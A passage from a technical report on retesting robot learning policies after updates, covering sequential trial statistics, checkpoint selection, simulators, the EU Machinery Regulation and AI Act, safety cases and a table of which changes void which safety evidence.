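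$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The scores $r$ and the stake $\xi_n$ lie between 0 and 1, and the software chooses the stake using only earlier trials. If the new version is no better on average, the account is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and conclude, with at most a 5% false-positive rate, that the new version is better. With a constant stake of 0.5, a win multiplies the account by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged, so eight wins without a loss are enough to reach 20.

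The same idea works for non-inferiority if the developer adds the margin $\Delta$ to the difference in scores. Each tie then raises the account slightly, because it is weak evidence that the new version is not worse by the full margin.

Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to recorded comparisons of two policies on five real-robot tasks. The original plan required 500 trials. The best method using only success and failure needed 376, while their own method needed 286 when it also used partial credit for completed steps. The best success-and-failure method reached a conclusion on only two tasks and used every available trial on the other three. Partial credit cannot shorten a collision test because it measures progress rather than harm.

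The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidate versions. Five versions form ten pairs, so splitting a 5% error budget equally leaves only 0.5% for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more of the budget to pairs that should be easy to separate. Once a pair is decided, its share passes to the others. This method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other rigorous methods. Developers can use simulator results to set the initial shares, as long as they do so before the real trials start. A misleading simulator may then waste trials, but it doesn't raise the error rate above its limit.

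All these tests assume that trials are independent and that conditions don't drift. If the old version runs on Monday and the new one on Friday, a camera that someone bumped on Wednesday could account for the whole difference in results. Alternating the two versions, with the order chosen at random, guards against this.

### Picking a checkpoint without spoiling the test

A training run produces many checkpoints, and if the developer picks the one with the best test score, that score tends to overestimate its true success rate. If ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50% and the developer tests each one 36 times, the best will score about 63% on average through luck alone.

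In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), the checkpoint chosen during the repair of a compressed policy succeeded in 24 of 36 rollouts on the scenes used for selection, but in 18 of 36 on new ones. Luck was probably not the only cause of the drop, because the selection scenes repeated layouts from the training recordings. Two neighbouring checkpoints scored 20 and 21 on the new scenes, but the paper reports the result for the checkpoint chosen in advance.

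Confidence intervals usually don't account for checkpoint selection, and *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that its own do not. The effect can be worse for rare harm. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a collision rate of 1%. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a collision, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If a developer ships that checkpoint and reports its clean record, the record is very little evidence of a lower collision rate.

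The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of starts, freeze it, and test it once on another. Abbas and Seraj did this with practice and held-out seeds. Their main edit raised success from 3 to 25 of 32 rollouts on the practice seeds, and from 27 to 106 of 128 on the held-out seeds, so a large improvement can still appear on starts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. If the held-out result leads to another round of training, those starts become practice starts, and the next version must be tested on new ones.

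### Simulators, video models and rankings without rollouts

Simulators can run thousands of rollouts, but their agreement with real robots has to be measured for each use. Simulated and real results agreed in the drawer experiments but not in the quantization tests, where large losses on real tasks did not appear in LIBERO. Simulation is therefore useful for finding failures to investigate, but passing there is weak grounds for skipping real trials.

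A video world model is a network that generates the camera images that should follow a robot's actions. The policy acts on these images, so no physical robot is needed. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) trained such a model on 381 hours of recordings from a robot clearing a table. The model can also estimate the action from the images. If that estimate drifts too far from the policy's real command, the software ends the rollout, because the video no longer shows what the robot would do.

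They ran seven $\pi_{0.5}$ checkpoints from the same 36 or 37 starts on the real robot and in generated video. People then scored whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object, and put it in the right place, without knowing which videos were real. Real and generated success rates had a correlation of 0.929 across the 21 combinations of checkpoint and criterion. The correlation was 0.984 for checkpoints trained on the familiar task and 0.870 for a reversed version of the task, which the video model had not seen in training.

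These results are good, but the main figure makes the evaluator look more precise than it is. Following the instruction was much easier than placing the object, so an evaluator that gave every checkpoint the same three scores, equal to the real averages for each criterion, would already reach a correlation of 0.76. None of the criteria measures collisions or force. The model is also slower than real time, taking 2.3 seconds on one processor to generate 1.6 seconds of robot motion, so the time savings come mainly from running many copies at once and not having to reset a table.

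Generated video can also be dangerously wrong by showing success where the real robot would have failed, according to *No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026). They reviewed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that the cheaper and faster ones tend to be less trustworthy.

The least demanding substitute uses no rollouts. At a 2026 robot competition described in *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), teams could use the real robot only a few times a day, so one team picked checkpoints by their action error on held-out recordings. This helped reveal overfitting, but the error did not always match success on the real robot.

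In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) improve on action error in two ways. Their score ignores differences no larger than those between successful recordings at similar moments, so it allows little deviation when a robot fits a lid and more when the arm crosses open space. It also multiplies the scores over time, so a serious early mistake lowers the weight of everything after it. For example, scores of 1, 0.5 and 1 at three moments give running products of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. In one test, they disturbed a policy either slightly throughout the task or strongly at the critical moments. Average action error was almost the same, but success fell by 4 points in the first case and 40 in the second. The new score fell by 1.4% and 52.7%.

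In simulation, the new score's ranking of 12 checkpoints had an average correlation of 0.83 with their actual order of success, compared with 0.52 for the usual validation loss. The top-ranked checkpoint was the best one in 44% of training runs, and the top five included the best in 95%. Agreement was also good in 1,800 real rollouts, half of them with $\pi_{0.5}$. The score is useful for deciding which checkpoints to try on the robot. However, it gives only a ranking, so it cannot show that the best checkpoint is good enough, and it uses only recordings of successful rollouts, so it does not measure how a policy behaves after a mistake.

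| Substitute | Best use | What still needs real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Finding regressions and dangerous scenes | Success and harm rates on the real robot |
| Video world model | Comparing checkpoints on familiar tasks | New tasks, contact force and rare harm |
| Ranking without rollouts | Reducing many checkpoints to a few | Whether any of them is acceptable |

### A worked test plan

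Suppose a robot clears five kinds of object from tables, and a developer has fine-tuned its policy and saved ten checkpoints. The results below are invented.

1. **Set the pass rules.** Overall success may be at most five points below that of the last fully tested version, so that small losses don't add up over several releases. No kind of object may show a significant loss, using a threshold of 0.01 because there are five comparisons. The rate of harmful contact must be below 1% with 95% confidence, both in ordinary scenes and when a padded dummy hand enters the workspace.
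2. **Choose a checkpoint.** Rank all ten without rollouts, run the best three from 40 practice starts each, and freeze the winner.
3. **Measure the noise.** Run the old version twice from each of 100 new starts. If 20 pairs have different outcomes, a five-point margin needs about 490 pairs, so plan for 500.
4. **Run the pairs.** Use 100 starts for each kind of object, including those from the previous step, and alternate the two versions in random order. People who don't know which version they are watching should label the outcomes.
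5. **Run the hazard scenes.** Test the new version 300 times with the dummy hand, varying where and when it enters.

The developer can stop testing as soon as the update can no longer pass, for instance after the second harmful contact in ordinary scenes or the first with the dummy hand. Stopping early to reject an update needs no statistical correction, because it cannot cause a bad update to pass.

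If nothing stops the test, it takes 1,520 rollouts. At two minutes each, including resets, that is about 51 hours of robot time. The paired results might look like this:

| Object | Gained | Lost | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 18 | 6 | +12 points |
| Plates | 14 | 8 | +6 points |
| Bottles | 15 | 7 | +8 points |
| Cutlery | 13 | 8 | +5 points |
| Glasses | 2 | 16 | −14 points |
| All | 62 | 45 | +3.4 points |

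The overall result passes easily, since even the pessimistic end of the interval is about zero. The 500 ordinary rollouts had one harmful contact, which gives an upper bound of 0.95% on the harmful-contact rate, and the 300 hazard trials had none, which gives 0.99%. Both bounds are just under the limit.

But the update fails on glasses, where the McNemar test gives $p = 0.0013$. The developer could keep the old version and its monitors for tables with glasses. If they retrain instead, the new checkpoint needs the same tests from fresh starts, because these results will have guided the retraining.

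## When the law treats an updated robot as a new one

In the European Union, a person who changes a robot or other machine enough takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer, even if the changed machine passes its technical tests. They must then carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the legal safety requirements. Whether a change is large enough has little to do with how far it moves a policy's success rate or collision rate.

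### The rules and their dates

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. On 20 January 2027, it will replace a 2006 directive. Industry groups had asked for at least 24 more months before its AI provisions applied, but they dropped that request in their updated paper of March 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

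Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended how the Machinery Regulation deals with AI. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. It removes most of the direct effect on machinery of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and instead requires the European Commission to add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. It does not change the definition of a substantial modification.

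| Text | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive (2006) | Binding through national laws | Until 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to it | Binding once the Commission adopts them | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Binding | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | Binding | From 2 August 2028 |
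| Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation | Not binding | Four chapters out by November 2026 |
| ISO 10218:2025, on industrial robots | Voluntary | Published in 2025 |
| US law on change plans for medical devices | Binding in the US, for medical devices only | Since December 2022 |

### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3 of the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

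1. Someone makes it "by physical or digital means" after the machine has reached the market or entered service. New weights can therefore count, just as a new arm can.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. That hazard or risk requires further protection. This means either guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

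The fourth condition excludes many technically significant updates. Suppose fine-tuning makes an arm approach people faster. If the existing laser scanner still stops it in time, the robot needs no new protective device and the change is not substantial. If the arm now needs a second scanner connected to the safety controller, the condition is met, even if the developer doesn't install one, because the definition depends on what protection the risk requires.

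Some hazards of learned policies fit this condition badly. Fine-tuning may enable a robot to put a power bank on a hot stove, as in the HazardArena tests, and neither a fence nor a stronger base would prevent that. A developer could add a model that checks each instruction, but it is unclear whether such software counts as a "protective device" under the definition. If it does not, a serious new hazard could fall outside the rule.

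The second condition is also open to dispute, because the definition does not specify when the manufacturer must have planned the change, or in how much detail. It could be read to treat every update the manufacturer ships as planned, or only those covered by the original risk assessment. The narrower reading seems better, because under the broader one a manufacturer's own updates would hardly ever count as substantial modifications. The safety requirements in Annex III also support the narrower reading, since they require the risk assessment to cover hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine.

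Official guidance does not yet resolve either question. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the Commission's guide, reported "slow progress" on substantial modification (*Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* shows that none of the four chapters available by 11 November covers the subject. The Regulation doesn't apply until January, so courts have not yet applied the definition to changes in a robot's weights. For now, developers can turn to industry advice such as FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a Dutch guide that stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation.

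### Who becomes the manufacturer

Article 18 gives the manufacturer's duties to whoever carries out a substantial modification. That person must prepare the technical documentation, complete the conformity assessment and declare, on their sole responsibility, that the machine complies. If the risk assessment shows that the change affects only one machine in a production line, the duties cover only that machine. Non-professional users who modify their own robots for their own use are exempt.

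Importers and distributors face a lower threshold under Article 17. They count as the manufacturer if they sell a machine under their own name or modify it in such a way that compliance "might be affected". A distributor who fine-tunes a robot before reselling it could therefore count as its manufacturer even if the robot needs no new guard.

For most machines, manufacturers carry out the assessment themselves. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, they must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, as the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms.

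### Safety components that learn

Two of the Part A categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the other covers machines with built-in systems that have such behaviour. Both apply only when the learned system ensures a safety function, meaning it carries out a measure intended to protect people.

A VLA policy that clears tables does not normally have the role of protecting people. A learned failure detector may, if the developer relies on the detector to stop the arm before it hits someone. The detector that Jadhav and colleagues built keeps learning in use, so it would be a clear case of self-evolving behaviour if it protected people in this way.

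A detector that developers train once and freeze is harder to classify, because it came from machine learning but its behaviour no longer evolves. The industry groups complained that nobody had settled what the two categories mean, and the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. The group's draft on the subject still lacked full approval in October 2026.

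Where a notified body is necessary, it assesses only the learning system built into the robot, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), which are guidance and not law. The body approves a design by issuing an EU type-examination certificate, which lasts up to five years. But under Annex VII the manufacturer must report changes that may affect the approved design's compliance, and these need additional approval. Retraining a certified detector can therefore require further approval from the notified body even when the change is not a substantial modification.

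Annex III adds two requirements that directly affect updates. First, control systems must log the versions of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that log for five years after each upload. A manifest for each release would supply much of this log. Second, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This requirement is easier to meet with a limit enforced outside the policy than with evidence from rollouts.

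### New weights, fine-tuning and a new gripper

**The maker ships new weights.** The change is digital and comes after sale, so it meets the first condition. If the original risk assessment covered such updates and the new version stays within it, the update is not a substantial modification. If the new weights let the robot handle knives, which the assessment didn't cover, the maker can less easily claim to have foreseen the change. It would need a new assessment if the knives also required a protective measure such as an interlocked guard. Robots that leave the factory with the new weights must comply in any case, as must robots already sold. If the maker has reason to believe that robots already sold don't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them.

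**The user fine-tunes.** A warehouse operator that fine-tunes the robot on its own recordings becomes the manufacturer if the change meets all four conditions. Whether the original maker foresaw the change may depend on what it supplied. A fine-tuning tool with stated limits on tasks, speed and data is good evidence that it planned for the change, but accessible weights alone are not. A person who fine-tunes a household robot for their own use does not become its manufacturer, although the robot may be just as dangerous.

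**An integrator swaps the gripper.** A robot arm supplied without a gripper may count as partly completed machinery, because it cannot yet perform a specific application. The integrator who first completes it and builds it into a working installation is then the manufacturer of the finished machine. A later gripper swap is a modification. For example, a longer gripper might reach past a fence or a scanner's protected zone. If the integrator has to add a protective device and alter the safety controller, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether redrawing an existing scanner's zone is substantial, since this changes the safety system without adding a device.

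In all three cases, technical revalidation can be necessary without a legal reassessment. A planned weight update may make the old collision count useless, even though the robot needs no new guard. Conversely, a distributor who sells an unchanged robot under its own name takes on the manufacturer's duties, but the old test results still apply because the robot behaves as before.

### The AI Act's test

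Article 3(23) of the AI Act has its own definition of a substantial modification. It is a change made after the system has reached the market or entered service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

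This definition is clearer about timing, because it refers to the initial assessment, and it covers more effects, because it can apply even when no new guards are needed. If a retrained detector misses more failures, it may no longer meet the Act's accuracy requirement, which would be enough to meet the definition. Under the Machinery Regulation, the same decline counts only if the robot needs further protection of the specified kinds.

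Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A frozen policy that is replaced with a new version every month does not continue to learn in this sense. Its provider would have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which also excludes planned changes.

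Since July 2026, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) have not applied to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. The amendment leaves only a few articles of the Act in force for that AI, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and final provisions. The AI requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. They do not have to reflect Article 43, so the Commission does not have to copy the allowance for predetermined changes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the real effect will depend on what these added requirements contain.

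The Act's rules for high-risk AI may not apply to ordinary VLA policies. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product. The product must also need a third-party assessment. On the first requirement, the amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that swings a heavy arm near people seems to meet this requirement. But if the manufacturer may assess the robot without a notified body, the policy is still not high-risk on this ground.

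The Act's own test still applies to robots with a listed high-risk use, such as a robot whose cameras are also used to rate warehouse workers' performance. For systems already on the market when those rules start on 2 December 2027, the Act generally applies only after a significant change in design. According to a recital to the Act, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

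### ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has a first part for robot makers and a second for integrators. Both parts require verification, which checks a design against the stated requirements, and validation, which checks that the finished robot or installation is safe for its intended use. The methods include inspection, measurement, practical tests and review of circuits and software. Makers must also supply instructions for the checks needed after a change to hardware or software that can affect a safety function.

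The standard concentrates on functions such as emergency stopping and speed limiting, which must work with a specified reliability regardless of what the rest of the software commands. It was not written around learned policies and gives no method for deciding whether new weights have made a robot more likely to grasp the wrong object. New weights may leave the validation intact if the validated limits cover every motion the arm can make, but if the integrator assumed that the arm would keep to certain paths, that assumption needs checking again.

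Following the standard is voluntary. Doing so gives a legal presumption of conformity only if the EU's Official Journal lists the standard under the Machinery Regulation, and only for the requirements the standard covers. In April 2026 the European Commission expected to add restrictions when it relisted older standards, particularly for new requirements such as AI safety. In August, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Regulation. Until they are available, the July amendment lets makers of high-risk systems use standards listed under the AI Act instead.

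### Approving changes before anyone makes them

US medical-device law goes further than either EU law in setting out a formal procedure for planned changes. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without filing a new application, even if those changes would otherwise require one. The FDA has since authorised AI-based devices with such plans.

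The FDA's guidance for AI software, which is not binding, recommends three parts. A robot version might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Invented example for a table-clearing robot |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain on new recordings of cups and plates, with the same arm, gripper and speed limit |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Rules for the data and training, paired trials against the last approved version, a fixed limit on harmful contact, and steps for release and rollback |
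| Assessment of their impact | How retraining could alter routes, refusals and the failure detector, and how the tests would reveal this |

The maker could not release an update under the plan if it failed the paired trials. The plan would not cover a new gripper, so the maker would have to follow the ordinary rules for changes.

The procedure shows that a regulator can approve a set of changes without seeing each finished version. It is weaker evidence that the approach would work for robots, because many AI-based medical devices analyse a fixed image, while a robot's movements change what it sees next. The legal setting also differs, since the FDA reviews the plan before any change, whereas most robot makers in the EU assess their own machines and no authority approves their list of foreseen updates.

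No one has therefore tested whether such a plan would persuade a European authority that a maker had foreseen a change. The plan would at least give the maker a dated record of its intentions, and it could include the team's own limits for when a change invalidates particular evidence.

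## Declaring in advance which changes void which evidence

A revalidation boundary specifies a change, the evidence that the change voids, and the tests that have to replace that evidence. If developers write it down before they train a new version, they can't quietly adjust it after a disappointing result. To choose the boundaries, they need a record of which evidence supports which claim about the robot.

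### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. For a warehouse arm, one claim might be that the arm does not injure people who reach into its workspace. The argument could be that a scanner slows the arm when someone approaches, and that a collision at the lower speed stays below a permitted force. The evidence would be tests of the scanner and measurements of the collision force.

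Writing out the argument shows what the evidence depends on. The force measurements support the claim only for the gripper that was tested, and only if the policy can't override the lower speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a safety case also list the changes that require restriction or revalidation. It warns against combining evidence without checking for shared causes of failure. For example, a failure detector and a takeover score that both depend on the wrist camera may fail together if someone moves the camera.

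### Tracing a change to the evidence

A large safety case has too many items to check by hand after every update. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, a team from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the company Siemens, gave each item of evidence and each assumption a set of searchable tags. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that detects obstacles by camera and brakes in an emergency. One claim in its safety case is that a false detection only wastes time, because nothing hits the vehicle from behind when it stops. They turned the supporting assumption into a formula, which in simplified form is

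$$d(t) \ge d_B \;\Rightarrow\; d(t') > 0 \quad \text{for } t \le t' \le t + t_B$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance to the vehicle behind at the moment of the false detection, $d_B$ is that vehicle's longest braking distance, and $t_B$ is the longest time the front vehicle takes to stop.

The formula's tags include "rear agent", "braking distance" and "detection". If the factory buys heavier vehicles, a search for "braking distance" finds the formula, and developers can check whether the vehicles still keep far enough apart. If developers retrain the camera's detector, a search for "detection" also finds the formula, but it still holds because it does not depend on how often false detections occur.

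Cheng and colleagues describe three responses to a change. If every item still holds, developers update the stored values and may repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If an item fails, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the argument itself no longer fits, people have to rewrite it.

Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, used software that also reruns the tests. They applied this software, the Evidential Tool Bus, to a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving. It links each claim to the programs that produce its evidence. Each claim is a rule that lists its inputs and the smaller claims it relies on. When a requirement changes, the software first repeats the checks that use it directly, including its translation into a formal specification.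 It rechecks the claims about the obstacle detector, path planner and controls, which depend on that specification, only if the new specification differs from the old one.

A robot developer could treat normalization statistics the same way. If new recordings produce the same statistics file, the developer can keep the results of any check that depends only on that file. But training nearly always changes the weights, so it affects every item tagged as depending on them.

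People still have to write the rules and tags, and neither method can find a dependency that nobody recorded. An item with a missing tag will look valid after every change. Developers can guard against this by repeating a random sample of the supposedly unaffected tests at each release.

It also helps to build the argument so that an update affects few items. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, did this for a self-driving car approaching a stopped one. They multiplied an upper limit on how often the situation occurs, an upper limit on how often the detector then misses the stopped car for too long, and an upper limit on how often that causes a crash:

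$$0.0022 \times 0.0000998 \times 1 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

The result is an upper limit on the probability of such a crash in any tenth of a second of driving. A retrained detector changes only the middle number, which developers can recompute from the same test data. A change to the car's speed, frame rate or tracking software affects more than that number, because those settings determine how many missed frames are too many (14 in the example).

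A VLA policy chooses the arm's path, so new weights can change both how often the arm comes near a person and how often it then makes a mistake. Only the harm from a given contact can be kept independent of the weights, by a limit outside the policy.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose contracts between components that state what each component guarantees while certain assumptions hold. If a new version meets the same contract, developers may need new evidence only for that component. A speed limit makes a good contract because software can check every command against it, but no comparable check exists for whether the robot picks up the object the person meant. The proposal is a research agenda, and for now it suits the parts around a VLA policy better than the policy itself.

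### The boundary table

The table below is a starting point based on the test results for each kind of update. The policy lead is responsible for the model, the hardware engineer for the robot's body and controller, and the safety engineer for the safety case. These roles are a suggestion, but the person who approves the safety evidence should not be the one whose update is waiting for approval.

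| Change | Evidence voided | Evidence that usually survives | Minimum retest | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Task success, collisions, refusals, takeover scores, detector results | Emergency stop; contact force and stopping distance under an external speed cap | Every task in paired trials, hazard scenes, all monitors | Policy lead, safety engineer |
| Compression | Response time and monitor results; task and hazard results until tests support them | Same hardware evidence; old task results after 8-bit rounding, if a paired test shows equivalence | Paired trials in standard and altered scenes, hazard scenes, slowest response, monitors; full tests for a distilled student | Policy lead, safety engineer |
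| Reward model | The check made before training; any detector or data filter that uses the model | All other evidence about the deployed policy, until someone trains it with the new reward | Reward check on current rollouts; after training, the tests for new weights | Policy lead; safety engineer if a monitor uses it |
| Detector threshold | False alarms, missed failures, warning time, operator workload | Policy results measured without the detector; hardware tests | Fresh rollouts with the new threshold active | Safety engineer |
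| Dataset | None until training, unless the robot loads new normalization statistics | All evidence for the old policy with its old statistics | Compare the statistics; after training, the tests for new weights, including tasks removed from the data | Policy lead |
| Camera | Task success, collisions, refusals, all monitors that use its images | Emergency stop; contact force if the mount's shape and weight stay the same | Image comparison, every task, hazard scenes, monitors | All three |
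| Gripper or arm | Nearly everything, including reach, contact force and stopping distance | Tests of an unchanged emergency-stop circuit, but not of how far the arm travels | Hardware measurements, probe motions, then the full set | All three |
| Action space | Everything voided by new weights, plus speed and timing tests | Emergency stop; force tests if external limits still apply | Inspect commands with the motors off, then speed tests and the full set | All three |
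| Controller | Motion, timing, force, task success, hazard and monitor results | Tests of image processing; emergency stop on a separate circuit | Probe motions, force and stopping distance, every task, hazard scenes, monitors | All three |

If an update matches several rows, the developer needs to run the tests from all of them and then test the complete release. The signatures do not determine whether the robot counts as new under the law.

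Some rows also need a threshold, set separately for each policy, such as how far a camera may move before the row applies. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy with 98.2% success on standard LIBERO tasks. On LIBERO-plus, its success rate was 96.2% with a changed starting pose but only 60.9% with a moved camera. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that raised success with moved cameras from 80.2% to 88.4%, but added only 0.3 points with changed starting poses. Developers can set the camera threshold by moving the camera in small steps until success drops, then choosing a distance well short of that point.

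### Force limits and emergency stops

New weights don't affect an emergency stop that has its own circuit. They can't make a collision harder than those already tested if the tests covered every pose the arm can reach and a separate controller caps the arm's speed and force.

A new gripper or payload is different because it changes the moving mass. For motion in a straight line, the stopping distance is about

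$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{m v^2}{2B}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the delay before braking, $m$ the moving mass and $B$ the braking force. In an invented example, a mass of 20 kg moves at 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a braking force of 50 newtons. It stops in 10 cm. With another 10 kg of payload it needs 12.5 cm. On a rotating arm, a load farther from the joint has a larger effect, so a long gripper can matter more than its weight suggests.

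Contact force also rises. If a trapped hand behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, the moving arm's energy goes into compressing it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \quad \text{so} \quad F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

The extra payload raises the peak force $F$ by 22% at the same speed. New policy weights affect both formulas only through the speed $v$, which the external cap limits.

In some robots, a learned model also sets how stiffly the arm resists being pushed, so new weights can void the force measurements too. *Physical AI* identifies this arrangement as a particular difficulty because new settings can affect stability and safety even when the controller's structure stays the same.

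### Three changes in one release

Suppose a warehouse arm packs boxed goods, and its developer wants it to pack bottles as well. The next release has weights fine-tuned on new recordings, 4-bit storage to save memory, and a wrist camera moved 3 cm to make room for a cable. The developer made the recordings before moving the camera. All the figures in this example are invented. A search of the safety case gives this list:

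| Evidence | Depends on | Voided by |
|---|---|---|
| Success and collision rates | Weights, precision, cameras, gripper, controller | All three changes |
| Tests with a dummy hand | Weights, precision, cameras, gripper, controller | All three changes |
| Detector's false alarms and missed failures | Weights, precision, cameras, threshold | All three changes |
| Response time | Precision, computer | 4-bit storage |
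| Contact force | Arm, gripper, camera bracket, payload, speed cap | New camera bracket |
| Stopping distance | Arm, gripper, payload, brakes, speed cap | Nothing, if the bottles and bracket add no weight |
| Emergency-stop circuit | Button, wiring, brakes | Nothing |

The bracket voids the force measurements because its edge could now be the first part to hit a hand. The developer then runs 500 trials of each configuration on the old packing tasks, with a margin of five points:

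| Configuration | Success |
|---|---|
| Current version | 92% |
| New weights | 93% |
| New weights, 4-bit storage | 92% |
| New weights, moved camera | 90% |
| All three changes | 81% |

No result except the last would cause concern. If the storage and camera changes did not interact, each would keep the same share of successes whether or not the other was present. With $s_0$ as the success rate of the new weights alone, and $s_Q$ and $s_C$ as the rates after adding 4-bit storage or the moved camera, the expected rate for the full release is

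$$\frac{s_Q\, s_C}{s_0} = \frac{92 \times 90}{93} \approx 89\%$$

The measured rate is eight points lower. Fei and colleagues also saw two changes together do more harm than their separate effects predicted. Their changes included moved cameras but not quantization, so their results do not show that this pair interacts. An interaction is still plausible, because in the quantization experiments the success rates of some 4-bit policies fell mainly in altered scenes.

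A moved camera can also be hard to notice. *Reflective VLA* (2026) points out that the images still look valid, but the same arm movement now shifts objects in the picture by a different amount. A check for blurred or missing images would not catch this.

The combined test shows that the release is not ready, but not why. The separate tests show that dropping either the 4-bit storage or the camera move would bring success back within the margin. They would be useful even if the full release had passed, because a gain from fine-tuning can hide a loss from compression, and because a technician who later refits the old bracket will create a combination that needs its own evidence.

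Separate tests can also make a good release look bad. If the developer had recorded the bottles with the camera in its new position, the new weights might do poorly with the old position and well with the new one. The combined test should therefore decide whether the release goes ahead, and the separate tests should help explain the result. To save time, the developer can run the separate tests with fewer trials or in simulation.

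Here the developer switches to 8-bit storage, and a new combined test gives 90%. Recalibrating the detector is the last change, since any later change to the policy or camera would void the new threshold. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of cruise control in cars, explains that adjusting a safety filter based on its calibration results changes the kind of episodes that follow, so the filter needs fresh calibration or another statistical bound. The same applies to an alarm that stops the arm, so the warehouse developer should freeze the threshold and check it on new rollouts with the alarm active. The developer then runs the dummy-hand and bottle tests and measures forces with the new bracket.

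### How boundaries fail

Comparing each release only with the last lets small losses add up. If the rule permits a loss of one point per release, eight releases can take success from 92% to 84% without breaking it. Testing each release for a significant loss against the previous one does not solve this. With 500 pairs, a fifth of which have different outcomes, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a true one-point loss only about 13% of the time, so the chance that all eight releases pass is roughly one in three. The same test against the original version would almost certainly detect the eight-point loss.

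Lee, Zhu and colleagues offer a safety-case pattern for systems that keep changing, but it is vulnerable to gradual drift because it mainly checks that the new version shows no statistically significant degradation from the previous version or an alternative system. The pattern also requires safety indicators to stay within preset limits, which can catch the drift if those limits never move.

Comparing each release with the last fully tested version helps, but each full test resets the baseline, so success can still fall from one full test to the next. Developers therefore also need fixed thresholds, such as at least 87% success on every task and harmful contact below 1%. These thresholds matter most after a change of gripper or arm, when the old version may not work on the new robot, making a paired comparison impossible.

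Nobody appears to have measured how far VLA policies drift over many releases. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds similarly limited evidence for world models. Studies have measured forgetting after updates, but few have tested whether safety conditions still hold after repeated updates.

The boundary should cover the whole manifest, not only the weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that stored memory, tool rules and workflows can change how a system based on a language model behaves while its weights stay the same. On a robot, the execution horizon and the normalization statistics can do this. The boundary should also cover the site, since Cheng and colleagues' factory vehicle may be safe on one shop floor but not on another with narrower corridors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds new users, payloads and network connections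 to these changes.

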